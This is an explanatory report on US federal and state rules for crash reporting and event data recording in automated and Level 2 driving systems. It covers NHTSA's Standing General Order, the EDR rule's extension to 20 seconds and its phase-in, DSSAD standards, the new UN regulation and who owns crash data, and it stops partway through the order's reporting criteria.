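# Event data recording and crash reporting for automated driving systems in the United States

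## Who must record and report crashes, and under what law

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can do all the driving for a sustained period, at least in some conditions. Robotaxis and driverless trucks use these systems. In the United States, the companies that build and run them answer for crashes mainly to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards and oversees recalls.

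Two federal duties concern crash data, and they come from different legal texts and apply to different companies. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required the companies it names to report certain crashes. Separately, a carmaker that fits a vehicle with an event data recorder (EDR) must ensure that the EDR stores its data in a set form. An EDR is a function that saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data when a crash passes a set threshold. A driverless heavy truck, for example, is subject to the reporting duty but not the EDR duty.

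### The levels of automation

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, uses the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation published by the standards body SAE International. A Level 1 feature helps with steering or speed, but not both at once. A Level 2 system controls both while an attentive human keeps driving. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances, but a human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no such human within its limited domain, so the people on board are passengers. A Level 5 system could drive everywhere.

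Levels 3 to 5 count as an ADS. The border between Level 2 and Level 3 matters most for crash reporting because the job of watching the road passes there from the driver to the system, which changes the kind of fault a regulator has to look for. In the first version of *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), NHTSA was concerned about an ADS's sensors, its software's decisions, its operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is designed to work) and its continual software updates. With Level 2, the agency was also concerned about the driver. A driver who trusts the feature too much is misusing it, but if the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse, the design that invites it may itself be a safety defect. NHTSA drew that reading from a 1975 appeals court ruling about General Motors pickup trucks.

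Reporting duties also differ between ADS and Level 2 systems. Companies must report the most serious crashes for both, but for an ADS they must also report crashes that end in a tow-away and many that only damage property. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice responding to public comments on the order, explains that the duties differ because an ADS does the entire driving task without driver involvement. One commenter asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the order, but the agency refused, saying Level 2 reports had already informed numerous investigations.

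Under earlier versions of the order, some companies mislabelled Level 2 systems as ADS and others did the reverse, according to NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. A prototype counts as an ADS if its mature form is meant to be one, even if a safety operator is at the wheel during testing, so a developer cannot avoid the stricter duties by pointing to the human in the driver's seat. However, the classification still depends on what the developer intends the system to become, which the developer knows best.

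### Certification before sale, oversight afterwards

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no federal official approves a car model before it goes on sale. If NHTSA later suspects a problem, it acts through defect investigations and recalls. In a recall, the manufacturer gives formal notice of a safety defect and repairs it, which for an ADS often means updating the software.

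In 2021, NHTSA set out two ways a company can lawfully put a vehicle with an ADS on public roads under federal law. The company can install the system in a vehicle that already meets every federal standard, which is simpler for anyone adding sensors and computers to an ordinary car. Or it can use a statutory exception or exemption. One exception lets established manufacturers test noncompliant vehicles if they agree not to sell them afterwards. State and local law applies in both cases.

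The exemption route matters most to companies whose vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox, which builds such a robotaxi, applied in September 2025 for exemption from parts of eight standards, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog of the law firm Covington. Zoox already had an exemption under another NHTSA programme, but it did not allow the company to charge for rides. NHTSA had not ruled on the new application by the end of June 2026.

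Neither route tests how well the system drives. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive, while keeping the same stopping distances. The agency called whether an ADS brakes at the right moment "an independent question". A manufacturer can therefore certify in good faith that the brakes work without certifying anything about the software that controls when they are applied. As a result, NHTSA relies heavily on what it can learn once the vehicles are on the road.

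NHTSA's authority comes from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act (the Safety Act). The Act covers "motor vehicle equipment" as well as vehicles, and NHTSA holds that both automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems are equipment. Under that reading, a firm that writes driving software is an equipment manufacturer even if it has never built a car. It must keep its product free of defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety, and recall the product if such a defect turns up. NHTSA does not have to wait for casualties, because a federal appeals court held in 1977 that the Act exists to prevent serious injuries from established defects before they happen.

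### The legal sources side by side

Four texts do most of the work. The first is a power and the other three are duties.

| Source | Who must act | What they must do | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 U.S.C. 30166(g) | Any person NHTSA chooses to order | File reports or answer specific questions | An order from NHTSA |
| Standing General Order 2021-01 | 106 named companies | Report certain crashes in which an ADS or Level 2 system was engaged | Service of the order, then notice of a crash |
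| 49 CFR Part 563 | Makers of light vehicles that have an EDR | Store set data in a set form | The choice to fit an EDR |
| 49 CFR Part 579, subpart C | Vehicle and equipment manufacturers, about 273 a year | File early warning reports on claims, complaints and field reports | The end of each quarter; for deaths and injuries, a claim or notice that alleges a defect |

Section 30166(g) lets NHTSA "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports", and "person" includes companies. The agency's procedural rule for such orders, 49 CFR 510.7, lets it prescribe the form of the answers and ask about a company's business, conduct, practices, management and ties to others. The power is not specific to automation. NHTSA first applied it to vehicle automation in June 2021, in an order it has amended three times, in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025.

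The Standing General Order applies only to the companies it lists, whereas a regulation would bind the whole industry. The current version was issued on 24 April 2025, took effect on 16 June 2025, and expires three years after its issue date. NHTSA plans to turn it into a regulation, and members of Congress have their own ideas about what should replace it.

The order's reporting requirements also need periodic approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid control number from that office. It last approved the requirements in March 2023, for three years, and in May 2026 NHTSA announced that it was applying to have the approval reinstated for another three. A company's lawyers will want to confirm the current status of the control number as well as the text of the order.

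Part 563, by contrast, does not require anyone to fit an EDR. NHTSA wrote it in 2006 to standardise recorders that carmakers were already installing voluntarily, and it still applies only "if equipped". Nearly all carmakers do install them. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) summarises comments from an advocacy group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which put the share of vehicles with one at more than 99 percent. But because installation is voluntary, manufacturers have some leverage. When NHTSA set a 2027 deadline for longer recordings, the carmakers' trade association warned that some companies might disable the recorder in models they could not redesign in time. NHTSA cited that risk when it moved the start to September 2028 and phased the change in over several years.

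Part 563 covers only vehicles with a gross weight rating of up to 8,500 pounds and an unloaded weight of up to 5,500 pounds, which excludes the heavy trucks that several companies now automate. None of the data elements it lists shows whether a human or an ADS was driving. A separate device, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), would record this with timestamped flags. A group from the engineering body IEEE asked NHTSA to adopt a DSSAD standard. NHTSA declined in May 2026 because the request went beyond the rule it was amending, and said it would keep treating event data recorders and DSSADs as separate matters.

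### Why the older reports were not enough

NHTSA's system for spotting defects early predates driverless cars. Under the TREAD Act, which Congress passed in 2000, manufacturers file early warning reports every quarter. NHTSA's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) lists their contents: production figures; deaths and injuries blamed on a defect; counts of property damage claims, consumer complaints and warranty claims; and field reports, which make up most of the volume. Between 2021 and 2023 manufacturers submitted about 106,000 field reports a year and about 6,900 reports of incidents with deaths or injuries in the United States.

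The system is good at detecting a part that keeps failing across a large fleet, but poor at detecting a single recent crash involving an ADS. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the agency's written case for the Standing General Order, gives several reasons for this.

A manufacturer has to report a death or injury only after a third party has made a claim or sent a notice that alleges a defect. An exchange about truck trailers in the 2025 notice shows how many crashes this rule can leave unreported. A member of the public listed seven fatal crashes that he believed trailer makers had failed to report. NHTSA found that only one might have met the conditions for reporting, and the lawsuit in that case came about 27 months after the crash. The agency's special crash investigators had examined another of the seven, but there was no sign that anyone had sent the manufacturer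 a claim, so the manufacturer had no duty to report the crash.

Quarterly reporting is also slow. Manufacturers have 60 days from the end of a quarter to file, so a claim that arrives on 1 January need not reach NHTSA until 30 May. By then the vehicle may have been scrapped and its software updated several times. NHTSA wants serious crashes reported within five days because evidence disappears. It wants less serious ADS crashes reported monthly instead of quarterly because companies can change these systems with over-the-air updates.

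Early warning reports also do not identify which vehicles had an ADS or a Level 2 system, so an analyst could not pick out the relevant crashes even if the reports were prompt and complete. Many of the companies that matter also have limited reporting duties or none. The fuller duties for cars apply to manufacturers of 5,000 or more light vehicles a year (FindLaw, *Reporting requirements for manufacturers of 5,000 or more light vehicles*). Smaller vehicle makers and most equipment makers report only fatal incidents. A robotaxi start-up with a few hundred vehicles would therefore report only fatal incidents, and a company that only operates an ADS fleet built by others would not have to report at all.

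The agency made these arguments for its own order in a filing where it had to show that it was not collecting the same information twice. They hold up anyway, because each follows from the terms of Part 579. A manufacturer covered by both systems must still file under both.

### Who is on the service list

The Standing General Order binds the companies on its attached service list, which NHTSA calls reporting entities. A company must report crashes it learns of ten or more days after NHTSA first served it with the order. NHTSA served the original order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The number later rose to about 114 and is now 106.

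NHTSA's current order names carmakers, from Ford, Toyota and Tesla to Ferrari and McLaren, and suppliers of parts, chips and software, such as Bosch, Mobileye, NVIDIA, Qualcomm and comma.ai. It also names Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility, which carry passengers, and Aurora, Kodiak, Waabi and Bot Auto, which work on trucks. Transdev and MV Transportation, which run transit services under contract, are listed because a company can be an operator without having built anything.

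Which crashes a company must watch for depends on its role:

- A vehicle manufacturer answers for vehicles it made, imported or operated that have an ADS or a Level 2 system.
- An equipment manufacturer answers for any vehicle that carries its ADS or Level 2 equipment, software included.
- An operator answers for the ADS vehicles it runs.

One crash can therefore involve several companies. For example, Waymo runs its system on Jaguar cars, and both Waymo and Jaguar Land Rover are on the list. Before 2025, each company might have had to file a report. Now one report is enough unless another company has materially different information, but each is still responsible for making sure that someone has filed.

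A listed company may have little to report. In its paperwork estimates, NHTSA expects about 43 companies to report Level 2 crashes each year and 67 to report ADS crashes. It has told a few listed companies that they need not file for now because they are not doing anything the order covers. It expects to add about four companies a year as new developers appear. A new company has no duty to report crashes under the order until NHTSA adds it to the list and serves it with the order, however many vehicles it has on the road. As a manufacturer, it would still have to tell NHTSA about any safety defect it found, under a separate section of the Safety Act.

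Under the order, "operator" means a company or other entity that runs ADS vehicles, and NHTSA states that individual owners, drivers and passengers have no reporting duties. Independent dealers and government bodies are also exempt. State law may still require a driver to report a crash to the police or a state agency.

The exemption matters little for robotaxis, whose operators monitor their fleets closely. It matters more for Level 2 systems, which are already on millions of mostly private cars. The manufacturer must report a crash, but the owner may be the only one who knows about it, and NHTSA accepts that some manufacturers never learn of a crash unless the owner contacts them.

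## What the vehicle has to record

Federal vehicle safety rules prescribe the contents of only one on-board crash record, the EDR, which remains optional. It describes the car's motion and its air bags. No federal rule specifies what an ADS must store about its own driving, so the developer decides whether and how to keep data that would explain the software's decisions.

### How an event data recorder works

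The EDR is usually part of the air bag control module, the computer that triggers the air bags. According to NHTSA, the module itself measures the impact, and it receives readings such as speed and pedal position from the car's other computers over an internal network.

While the car is running, the EDR holds the last few seconds of these readings in temporary memory and keeps overwriting them. If a crash meets the trigger, the EDR copies them into permanent memory along with the measurements of the impact. The crash may cut off the battery, so capacitors in the module store enough energy to fire the air bags and finish the copying. The required data include a flag that shows whether the EDR saved the complete file.

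Under NHTSA's Part 563, a change in the vehicle's forward speed of at least 8 km/h (about 5 mph) within 150 milliseconds triggers a recording, as does the firing of a restraint that cannot be reset, such as an air bag. Vehicles that also record sideways speed changes must apply the same threshold to those. Braking alone will not reach the threshold, because an emergency stop at 1 g, about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road, changes the car's speed by only 5.3 km/h in 150 milliseconds.

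If an air bag fires, the EDR must lock the record so that nothing can overwrite it. For minor crashes, it must be able to hold up to two events. The manufacturer may choose whether a new minor crash replaces an old one or goes unrecorded when the memory is full. An investigator who finds no record of a minor crash therefore cannot conclude that the crash was below the recording threshold.

Except for the throttle, engine speed and brake readings, the data must survive the federal frontal and side crash tests and stay readable for at least 10 days afterwards. The manufacturer must ensure that a tool for reading the event data recorder (EDR) is on sale within 90 days of the vehicle's first sale. Most manufacturers rely on a Bosch tool that supports 22 manufacturers and 55 brands worldwide, according to figures SAE gave NHTSA.

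### The data elements

Part 563 lists 15 elements that every EDR must store. This table groups them.

| Data | Period | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Speed; accelerator pedal or throttle position; brake on or off | The 5 seconds before the crash, rising to 20 | 2 a second, rising to 10 |
| Change in forward speed during the impact | Up to the first 250 milliseconds | 100 a second |
| Largest change in forward speed, and when it occurred | Up to the first 300 milliseconds | One value each |
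| Driver's seat belt; air bag warning lamp | One second before the crash | One value each |
| Firing times of the driver's and front passenger's frontal air bags | During the crash | One value each |
| Number of the event; time between two events; whether the file is complete | During or after the crash | One value each |
| Count of ignition cycles at the crash and at download | One second before the crash, and at download | One value each |

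A second list covers optional elements, such as steering angle, engine speed, anti-lock braking and stability control, which manufacturers must store in a prescribed format if they record them. Manufacturers may also record other data. NHTSA found that some 2021 models stored the status of cruise control, automatic emergency braking and lane departure warning.

The European requirements are broader than those in Part 563. UN Regulation 160, which has applied to all new cars and vans in Europe since July 2024, makes 23 pre-crash elements mandatory, while Part 563 requires a running series for only three.

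### From 5 seconds to 20

The original 2006 rule required 5 seconds of pre-crash data at 2 samples a second (2 Hz). In the FAST Act of 2015, Congress told NHTSA to study how long an EDR should record and then set the period by regulation. The resulting rule, issued in December 2024, raised the requirement to 20 seconds at 10 Hz for the three running series and the four optional ones named above.

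A car at a steady 60 mph travels 26.8 metres a second. A 5-second record at 2 Hz covers the last 134 metres before the crash, with 11 readings of each data element, one every 13.4 metres. A 20-second record at 10 Hz covers 536 metres, a third of a mile, with 201 readings, one every 2.7 metres. If a driver taps and releases the brake within half a second, a 2 Hz record can miss it because the tap may fall between two readings. A 10 Hz record will normally catch it.

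The timing of the readings can still be imprecise, however. A footnote that NHTSA kept in the amended rule allows a reading labelled "one second before the crash" to come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself. At 60 mph the car covers about 30 metres in that time, about eleven times the distance it covers between readings at 10 Hz. Many EDRs may be much more precise, but matching labels do not guarantee that a brake reading and a speed reading were taken at the same moment.

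The 2024 rule set a single compliance date of September 2027 for most vehicles. In May 2026 NHTSA replaced that date with a phase-in, and manufacturers may comply early.

| Vehicles built | Who must comply with 20 seconds at 10 Hz |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2028 to 31 August 2029 | 25% of each manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles |
| 1 September 2029 to 31 August 2030 | 50% |
| 1 September 2030 to 31 August 2031 | 75% |
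| From 1 September 2031 | 100% |
| From 1 September 2032 | Also manufacturers of fewer than 5,000 vehicles a year for the US market, and those selling three or fewer car lines |
| From 1 September 2033 | Also vehicles built in two or more stages, or altered after certification |

Until its compliance date, a vehicle only has to meet the old standard of 5 seconds of data at 2 Hz, so for several years two cars of the same age may hold very different records. Manufacturers must tell NHTSA each year how many of their vehicles meet the new standard and keep those vehicles' identification numbers until the end of 2033. A member of the public suggested that NHTSA publish summaries of these reports. The agency said it would consider this but doubted that the benefit would justify the work.

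A robotaxi maker that builds few vehicles would have until 2032 to comply. A company that adds sensors and computers to finished cars before their first sale may count as an alterer, in which case it would have until 2033.

### The study behind the 20 seconds

The 20-second figure comes from the EDR Duration Study, which Virginia Tech researchers carried out for NHTSA. They looked at rear-end, intersection and road-departure crashes, which together make up about 70 percent of passenger vehicle crashes.

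In the first phase, researchers used EDR records from a national crash database to check whether the 5-second window included the start of the driver's evasive action. NHTSA reports that the window missed the start of steering in 80 percent of rear-end crashes, 64 percent of intersection crashes and 88 percent of road departures. It captured the start of braking more often, but NHTSA reports that about 35 percent of the drivers who braked had started before the window opened.

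EDR data could not show how long the recording window should be, because most of the recorders recorded no more than 5 seconds. The second phase therefore used two "naturalistic" studies, in which instrumented cars had continuously recorded volunteers' ordinary driving, to measure how long the relevant manoeuvres took from start to finish. Manoeuvres in rear-end situations took 4.5 seconds at the median and 12.3 seconds at the 90th percentile. Drifting out of a lane and recovering took 3.2 and 6.0 seconds, respectively. Approaching and crossing an intersection took 12.6 to 15.1 seconds at the median and 16.0 to 18.6 seconds at the 90th percentile, depending on the number of lanes.

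Intersection crossings determined the length of the recording window, since 12.3 seconds would have covered 90 percent of cases without them. NHTSA also says that 5 seconds captures less than 1 percent of "total intersection event time", 15 seconds 50 percent, and 20 seconds 95 percent. These figures make more sense as the share of crossings that fit entirely inside the window, because 5 seconds would capture about a third of the time in a 15-second crossing, not less than 1 percent.

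SAE's EDR committee, which represents many of the engineers who design and read these devices, objected that the researchers had measured how long drivers take to do things, while Congress had asked what investigators need to find the cause of a crash. The committee argued that the extra seconds would almost always show a car cruising steadily. It also pointed out that the cars in the first phase were old. Many lacked automatic braking and stability control, and some of their recorders registered steering only in steps of 16 degrees, so smaller movements did not show up. General Motors, which had already voluntarily extended its newest EDR to 8 seconds, said that 8 seconds was more than enough.

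NHTSA replied that driver error contributes to most crashes, so the driver's actions are the right thing to measure. It added that anti-lock brakes in the second-phase data activated between 2 and 9 seconds before the crash, which a 5-second window would partly miss. This rebuts the claim that 5 seconds is enough, but it is much weaker evidence that 20 seconds is better than 12. NHTSA chose 20 seconds because it wanted a complete record of an intersection crossing, for example to see whether a driver rolled through a stop sign. It conceded that it could not quantify the safety benefit, and said the study had not been designed to prove one.

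Longer records have helped in defect investigations, though, and EDR data has been useful to NHTSA before. In 2010, the agency began collecting data from Toyota EDRs after complaints that cars had accelerated on their own. The data helped it find the cause of individual crashes and supported the recalls.

### Memory, reserve power and the delay

The industry's main practical objection was that recording more data requires more memory, and that the module has to write it all while running on its capacitors.

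NHTSA calculated that the seven affected elements need 1,330 more readings per crash (190 for each), or about 1.3 kilobytes. Storing only the three mandatory series would add about 570 bytes. Many newer modules have 32 kilobytes of memory or more. SAE said suppliers expected memory needs to grow 8.5 times, and General Motors said its newest design would need about 11.5 times as much memory per crash, 8,260 bytes instead of 720.

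Most of the disagreement over memory is about which data elements to count. General Motors records 46 pre-crash elements and would prefer to sample them all at one rate, which keeps the software simpler. NHTSA counted only the elements in the rule and noted that some EDRs already record different elements at different rates. By that count, the extra memory is small, and any larger increase results from a manufacturer's design preference. But a manufacturer that wanted to avoid the expense might drop some of its voluntary elements. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, warned that some might stop recording the status of driver-assistance systems, which is the EDR data most relevant to automation.

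The association pointed out that NHTSA's estimate of the capacitor size needed for reserve power was off by a factor of about 1,000. NHTSA admitted that it had priced capacitors in microfarads when it should have used millifarads. When it repeated the calculation with the correct size, the extra cost was still two cents. Component prices leave out the redesign and testing that follow, and here the estimates differ widely. NHTSA put the cost at $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle. The association put it at $5.40, plus $8.4 million per manufacturer for development and testing, or about $231 million across the industry in the first year.

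In December 2024 NHTSA found no compelling reason for a phase-in, noted that manufacturers met much shorter deadlines in Europe and Japan, and said it did not share the concern that companies would switch off their EDRs. By May 2026 it was citing that risk as a reason for delay. Both carmakers and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body that supported longer recording, had raised the concern.

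Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposed the delay, arguing that the change needed only minor software work and a little memory, and that full compliance in 2031 would come more than a decade after the deadline in the FAST Act. The IEEE group that had asked for a DSSAD standard called the delay a "failure of regulatory duty". NHTSA replied that the Act set a deadline for issuing the rule but not for manufacturers to comply, and that a rushed schedule would impose costs out of proportion to the benefits.

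The agency's case depends on how many manufacturers would have disabled their recorders, and nobody has published a count. The phase-in also leaves some incentive to do so, because its percentages apply only to vehicles that have an EDR. A manufacturer could still improve its compliance rate by removing the recorder from an old model.

Carmakers also complained that the United States was diverging from the rest of the world, since China, Japan, Korea and the European Union all accept 5 seconds of data at 2 Hz. That gap may narrow, because the UN working group on recorders chose 10 Hz in March 2026 for the next version of its EDR rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks international vehicle regulation.

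### What an EDR leaves out when an ADS is driving

Twenty seconds of better data will not help much in investigating an ADS crash, because the required elements describe a human driver's actions. NHTSA's Part 563 defines "service brake, on or off" as the status of a sensor that detects whether someone pressed the brake pedal, and "engine throttle" as the acceleration the driver requested with the accelerator pedal. An ADS can brake and accelerate without moving either pedal. If a robotaxi brakes hard and still hits a parked van, its EDR could show a falling speed with the brake "off" and the accelerator at zero. An investigator who did not know that an ADS was driving could conclude that nobody reacted.

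The lack of any record of who was driving is a particular problem when a crash follows a Level 3 system's request for the human to take over. Investigators need to know when the system made the request and when the human responded, but the EDR stores neither time.

The EDR stores nothing about what the ADS detected or planned. Suppose a car fails to stop for a pedestrian. The sensors may have missed the person, the software may have classified the person as something else, or it may have predicted that the person would wait at the kerb. Each fault calls for a different repair, and all three can produce the same speed trace. The EDR also does not show whether a remote assistant, an employee who advises the vehicle from a distance, gave it an instruction shortly before the crash.

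Many crashes, including some of the most serious, change a vehicle's speed too little to trigger a recording. If a 2,000-kilogram car hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 60 mph and carries the person along, conservation of momentum implies that the car slows by only about 3.7 km/h. That is less than half the 8 km/h threshold, though the collision would probably kill the pedestrian. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety suggested making the activation of automatic emergency braking a trigger as well. NHTSA said this was outside the scope of its rulemaking, and gave the same answer to requests for data on automation.

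Developers fill these gaps with their own logs, which are far more detailed than any EDR record. When a company reports a crash to NHTSA, it can list the available records in the form's "data availability" field. For an ADS, most of that data exists because the developer chose to collect it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency that investigates crashes but cannot make rules. In 2017, after investigating a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance feature drove under a truck trailer, the board recommended that the Department of Transportation define the data needed to understand an automated control system's part in a crash, and that NHTSA use the definition as a benchmark for new vehicles. It also recommended a standard format for reporting crashes and the miles driven with such systems. The Standing General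 Order now provides a format for reporting crashes, but it does not collect the miles. The recommendation on recording has not led to a requirement. When NHTSA proposed longer EDR recordings in 2022, the board told the agency that investigators of crashes involving driver assistance needed more kinds of data, and Part 563 still does not include them.

### Recorders designed for automated driving

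A DSSAD records flags for events such as when the ADS is switched on or off. It does this throughout the vehicle's use and doesn't need a crash to start recording, so an investigator can establish whether the ADS or a human was driving even after a collision too mild to trigger the EDR.

*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, explains the legal importance of the flags that show whether the ADS was in control. If they show that it was in control at the time of a crash, in Great Britain the company that answers for the system is responsible and the person in the driving seat is not liable. The flags also protect the company if the human had taken over.

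Three documents set out what such a recorder should hold.

- UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive within a lane on certain roads. It makes a DSSAD compulsory for them. The slides by Doherty (2021) on the UN recorder group's work describe it as a requirement for countries that belong to a 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals. The United States does not belong to it.
- IEEE 1616.1-2023 is a voluntary engineering standard. It defines the measurements that a DSSAD should store in vehicles of Levels 3 to 5, and its backers also promote it as a way to secure the data with encrypted keys.
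- SAE J3197 is a voluntary recommended practice for an "ADS data logger". It defines a minimum set of data elements and a common format for the seconds around a crash, to supplement the EDR. Bosch suggested it to NHTSA as one option for recording the state of the driver and the ADS.

The IEEE group that asked NHTSA to write its standard into Part 563 argued that a DSSAD would provide a "Scientific Witness" able to tell human from machine operation, and that 60 other countries had already adopted comparable solutions. NHTSA refused, partly because the request went beyond the rule the agency was amending and would have required a new round of public notice and comment. The agency also noted that the FAST Act required it to set the recording period and did not mention automation data, and that the UN was still negotiating global rules on ADS that might include a DSSAD.

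None of these reasons concerns the merits of the standard. The procedural reason is sound, since an agency that adds a major requirement without first proposing it risks a lawsuit. But NHTSA could have started a separate rulemaking at any time since it first heard these requests, and the argument for waiting for the UN became much weaker a few weeks later.

### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

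The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted global rules for ADS on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. Of the two parallel texts, Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement to which the United States belongs, and UN Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 agreement. The United Nations (2026) circulated Regulation 185 in July with a six-month period for objections, so it cannot count as adopted before early 2027.

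Both texts centre on a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough to put on the road. The draft global regulation set no single numerical threshold for performance, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note by the law firm Sidley. One specific requirement is that vehicles carry a DSSAD so that safety data is available for oversight (UN News, 2026).

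The details come from guidance that the UN recorder group drafted and then transferred to an annex of the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises what the device should store:

- timestamped events, including each activation and deactivation of the ADS, each exit from its operational design domain, and each fallback response, in which the system hands over or brings the vehicle to a safe state;
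- a running series of data around a triggering event such as a collision, including the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors.

This series includes images, which a correction to the draft in spring 2026 made mandatory from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The images would fill some of the largest gaps in Part 563, whose definition of event data excludes audio and video, and would let an investigator compare the scene with what the sensors reported. However, the summaries do not mention recording what the software planned to do or what instructions remote assistants gave.

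The new rules also make NHTSA's distinction between the two kinds of recorder less clear, because the UN's DSSAD stores a running series of data as well as flags.

For heavy vehicles, the UN rules tie part of the recording to the triggers of a separate EDR regulation. In May 2026, OICA and CLEPA, which represent vehicle manufacturers and European parts suppliers, argued in *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that several of those triggers are poor signs of a crash. One fires on sudden deceleration, which they said is too sensitive for storing detailed data over several months. Another fires when the vehicle makes its last stop. They proposed relying on actual collision detection, with an additional trigger linked to the restraints or designed for the purpose. If a recorder triggers too often, routine braking can fill the memory and push out the record of a crash.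 The obvious alternative is more storage, which the groups' members would have to pay for.

None of this is binding in the United States yet. American officials helped write the rules and co-chair the recorder group, and at a UN meeting in January 2026 the US representative said her country was proud of the work, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). That month NHTSA (2026) asked for public comment on the draft to help decide the government's position and possible domestic action. UN News listed the United States among the regulation's supporters.

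Under the 1998 agreement, a country that votes for a global regulation must begin its own process to consider adopting it. NHTSA acknowledges that a US vote in favour would oblige it to open a rulemaking, but the agency could still adopt a weaker version or none. A company that sells in several markets will probably build a compliant DSSAD anyway, but no federal rule requires a robotaxi operator that works only in American cities to do so.

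### California's 30 seconds

California already requires a record of what an ADS's sensors detected. Under Section 38750 of the state's Vehicle Code, passed in 2012, manufacturers that want to operate automated vehicles on public roads beyond the testing stage must certify that each vehicle has a mechanism that stores the system's sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision. This mechanism must be separate from any other recorder the law requires.

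The duty applies to any collision with another vehicle, an object or a person while the vehicle is in autonomous mode. It has no severity threshold, so it includes pedestrian collisions that may not trigger an EDR. The mechanism must store the data in read-only form until someone downloads it, and the data must remain available for three years after the collision.

The statute does not specify the sensors, the sampling rate or the file format, so two companies could both comply with records that an investigator could not easily compare. Sensor data shows what the cameras, radar and lidar (a laser-based sensor) detected, but not how the software interpreted it. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed a broad rewrite of its automated vehicle regulations in 2025, and an applicant needs to check the regulations in force as well as the statute.

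### Who owns the data and who may read it

The Driver Privacy Act of 2015, which Congress passed as part of the FAST Act, makes the data in an EDR the property of the vehicle's owner, or of the lessee if the vehicle is leased. Nobody else may retrieve it except in these cases:

- a court or an administrative authority with jurisdiction authorises it;
- the owner or lessee consents;
- NHTSA or the NTSB needs it for an investigation or inspection that federal law authorises, and does not disclose personal information;
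- emergency medical responders need it;
- researchers use it to study traffic safety without disclosing personal information or the vehicle identification number.

The Act protects the driver of a private car, but a robotaxi belongs to a company, so the same rule makes its EDR data the company's property. An injured pedestrian or passenger needs the company's consent or a court order to get the data. NHTSA can obtain the data through the investigation exception, which refers to the same section of the Safety Act that supports the Standing General Order.

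The Act covers only data from an EDR as Part 563 defines it. That definition excludes video, and most likely also a DSSAD's flags and a developer's own logs. Access to those records depends on contracts, state privacy law and the powers of courts and regulators. If NHTSA ever requires a DSSAD, someone will have to decide who owns its months-long record of when a private owner let the car drive itself.

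Longer recordings have revived an argument about privacy. SAE said that NHTSA had cut its original 2004 proposal of 8 seconds to 5 to protect drivers, and asked for evidence of a public benefit that would justify 20. NHTSA says it made the cut because it feared that a longer recording would overload the processors of the time and lose data. The agency also points out that an EDR stores no names or locations and overwrites its readings unless a crash occurs. However, it requires owner's manuals to warn that police and others could combine EDR data with the personal details they routinely collect after a crash.

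Legal ownership of the data does not prevent others from copying or deleting it. The IEEE group warned that a third party could do so through the diagnostic port after a crash, and proposed encrypted keys that only the owner and legally authorised readers could use. In response, NHTSA relied on the Driver Privacy Act for privacy and declined to adopt the standard that includes these keys. Part 563 requires manufacturers to make a tool for reading the data commercially available, but does not require them to prevent unauthorised access.

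## Deciding whether a crash must be reported to NHTSA

Under the Standing General Order, a company must report a crash when it learns of facts that meet the order's criteria, whether from a sensor log or a newspaper. This duty does not depend on what the vehicle's recorder holds. A company on the service list can apply the third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, by asking five questions in order. If the answer to any of the first four is no, no report is due.

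1. Did it happen on a publicly accessible road in the United States or its territories?
2. Was it a crash, as the order defines one, and was the company's vehicle involved?
3. Was the vehicle's ADS or Level 2 system engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended?
4. Has the company received notice of the crash?
5. Was it severe enough, and if so, is the report due within five days or by the middle of the next month?

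### Road, impact and involvement

The order does not define "publicly accessible road". A closed test track is not one, but whether a supermarket car park counts is a matter of judgement.

NHTSA defines a crash as "any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user" or property that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death. The definition sets no minimum amount of harm but requires an impact, so hard braking that breaks a robotaxi passenger's wrist is not a crash if the vehicle hits nothing.

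A vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything, if its steering, braking, acceleration or other behaviour contributed to another vehicle's collision, or if somebody alleges that it did. Several commenters raised concerns about this definition in 2026, but NHTSA kept it, saying that it was broad and objective and spared companies subjective judgements. Deciding whether hard braking "contributed" to a collision seems to require such a judgement, but in practice the word "alleged" removes most of the difficulty, because a company that has heard the allegation does not need to decide whether it is true.

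### The 30 seconds

The definition of "engaged" includes failed attempts to switch the system on. If a driver tries 20 seconds before a crash and the system does not turn on, it still counts as engaged.

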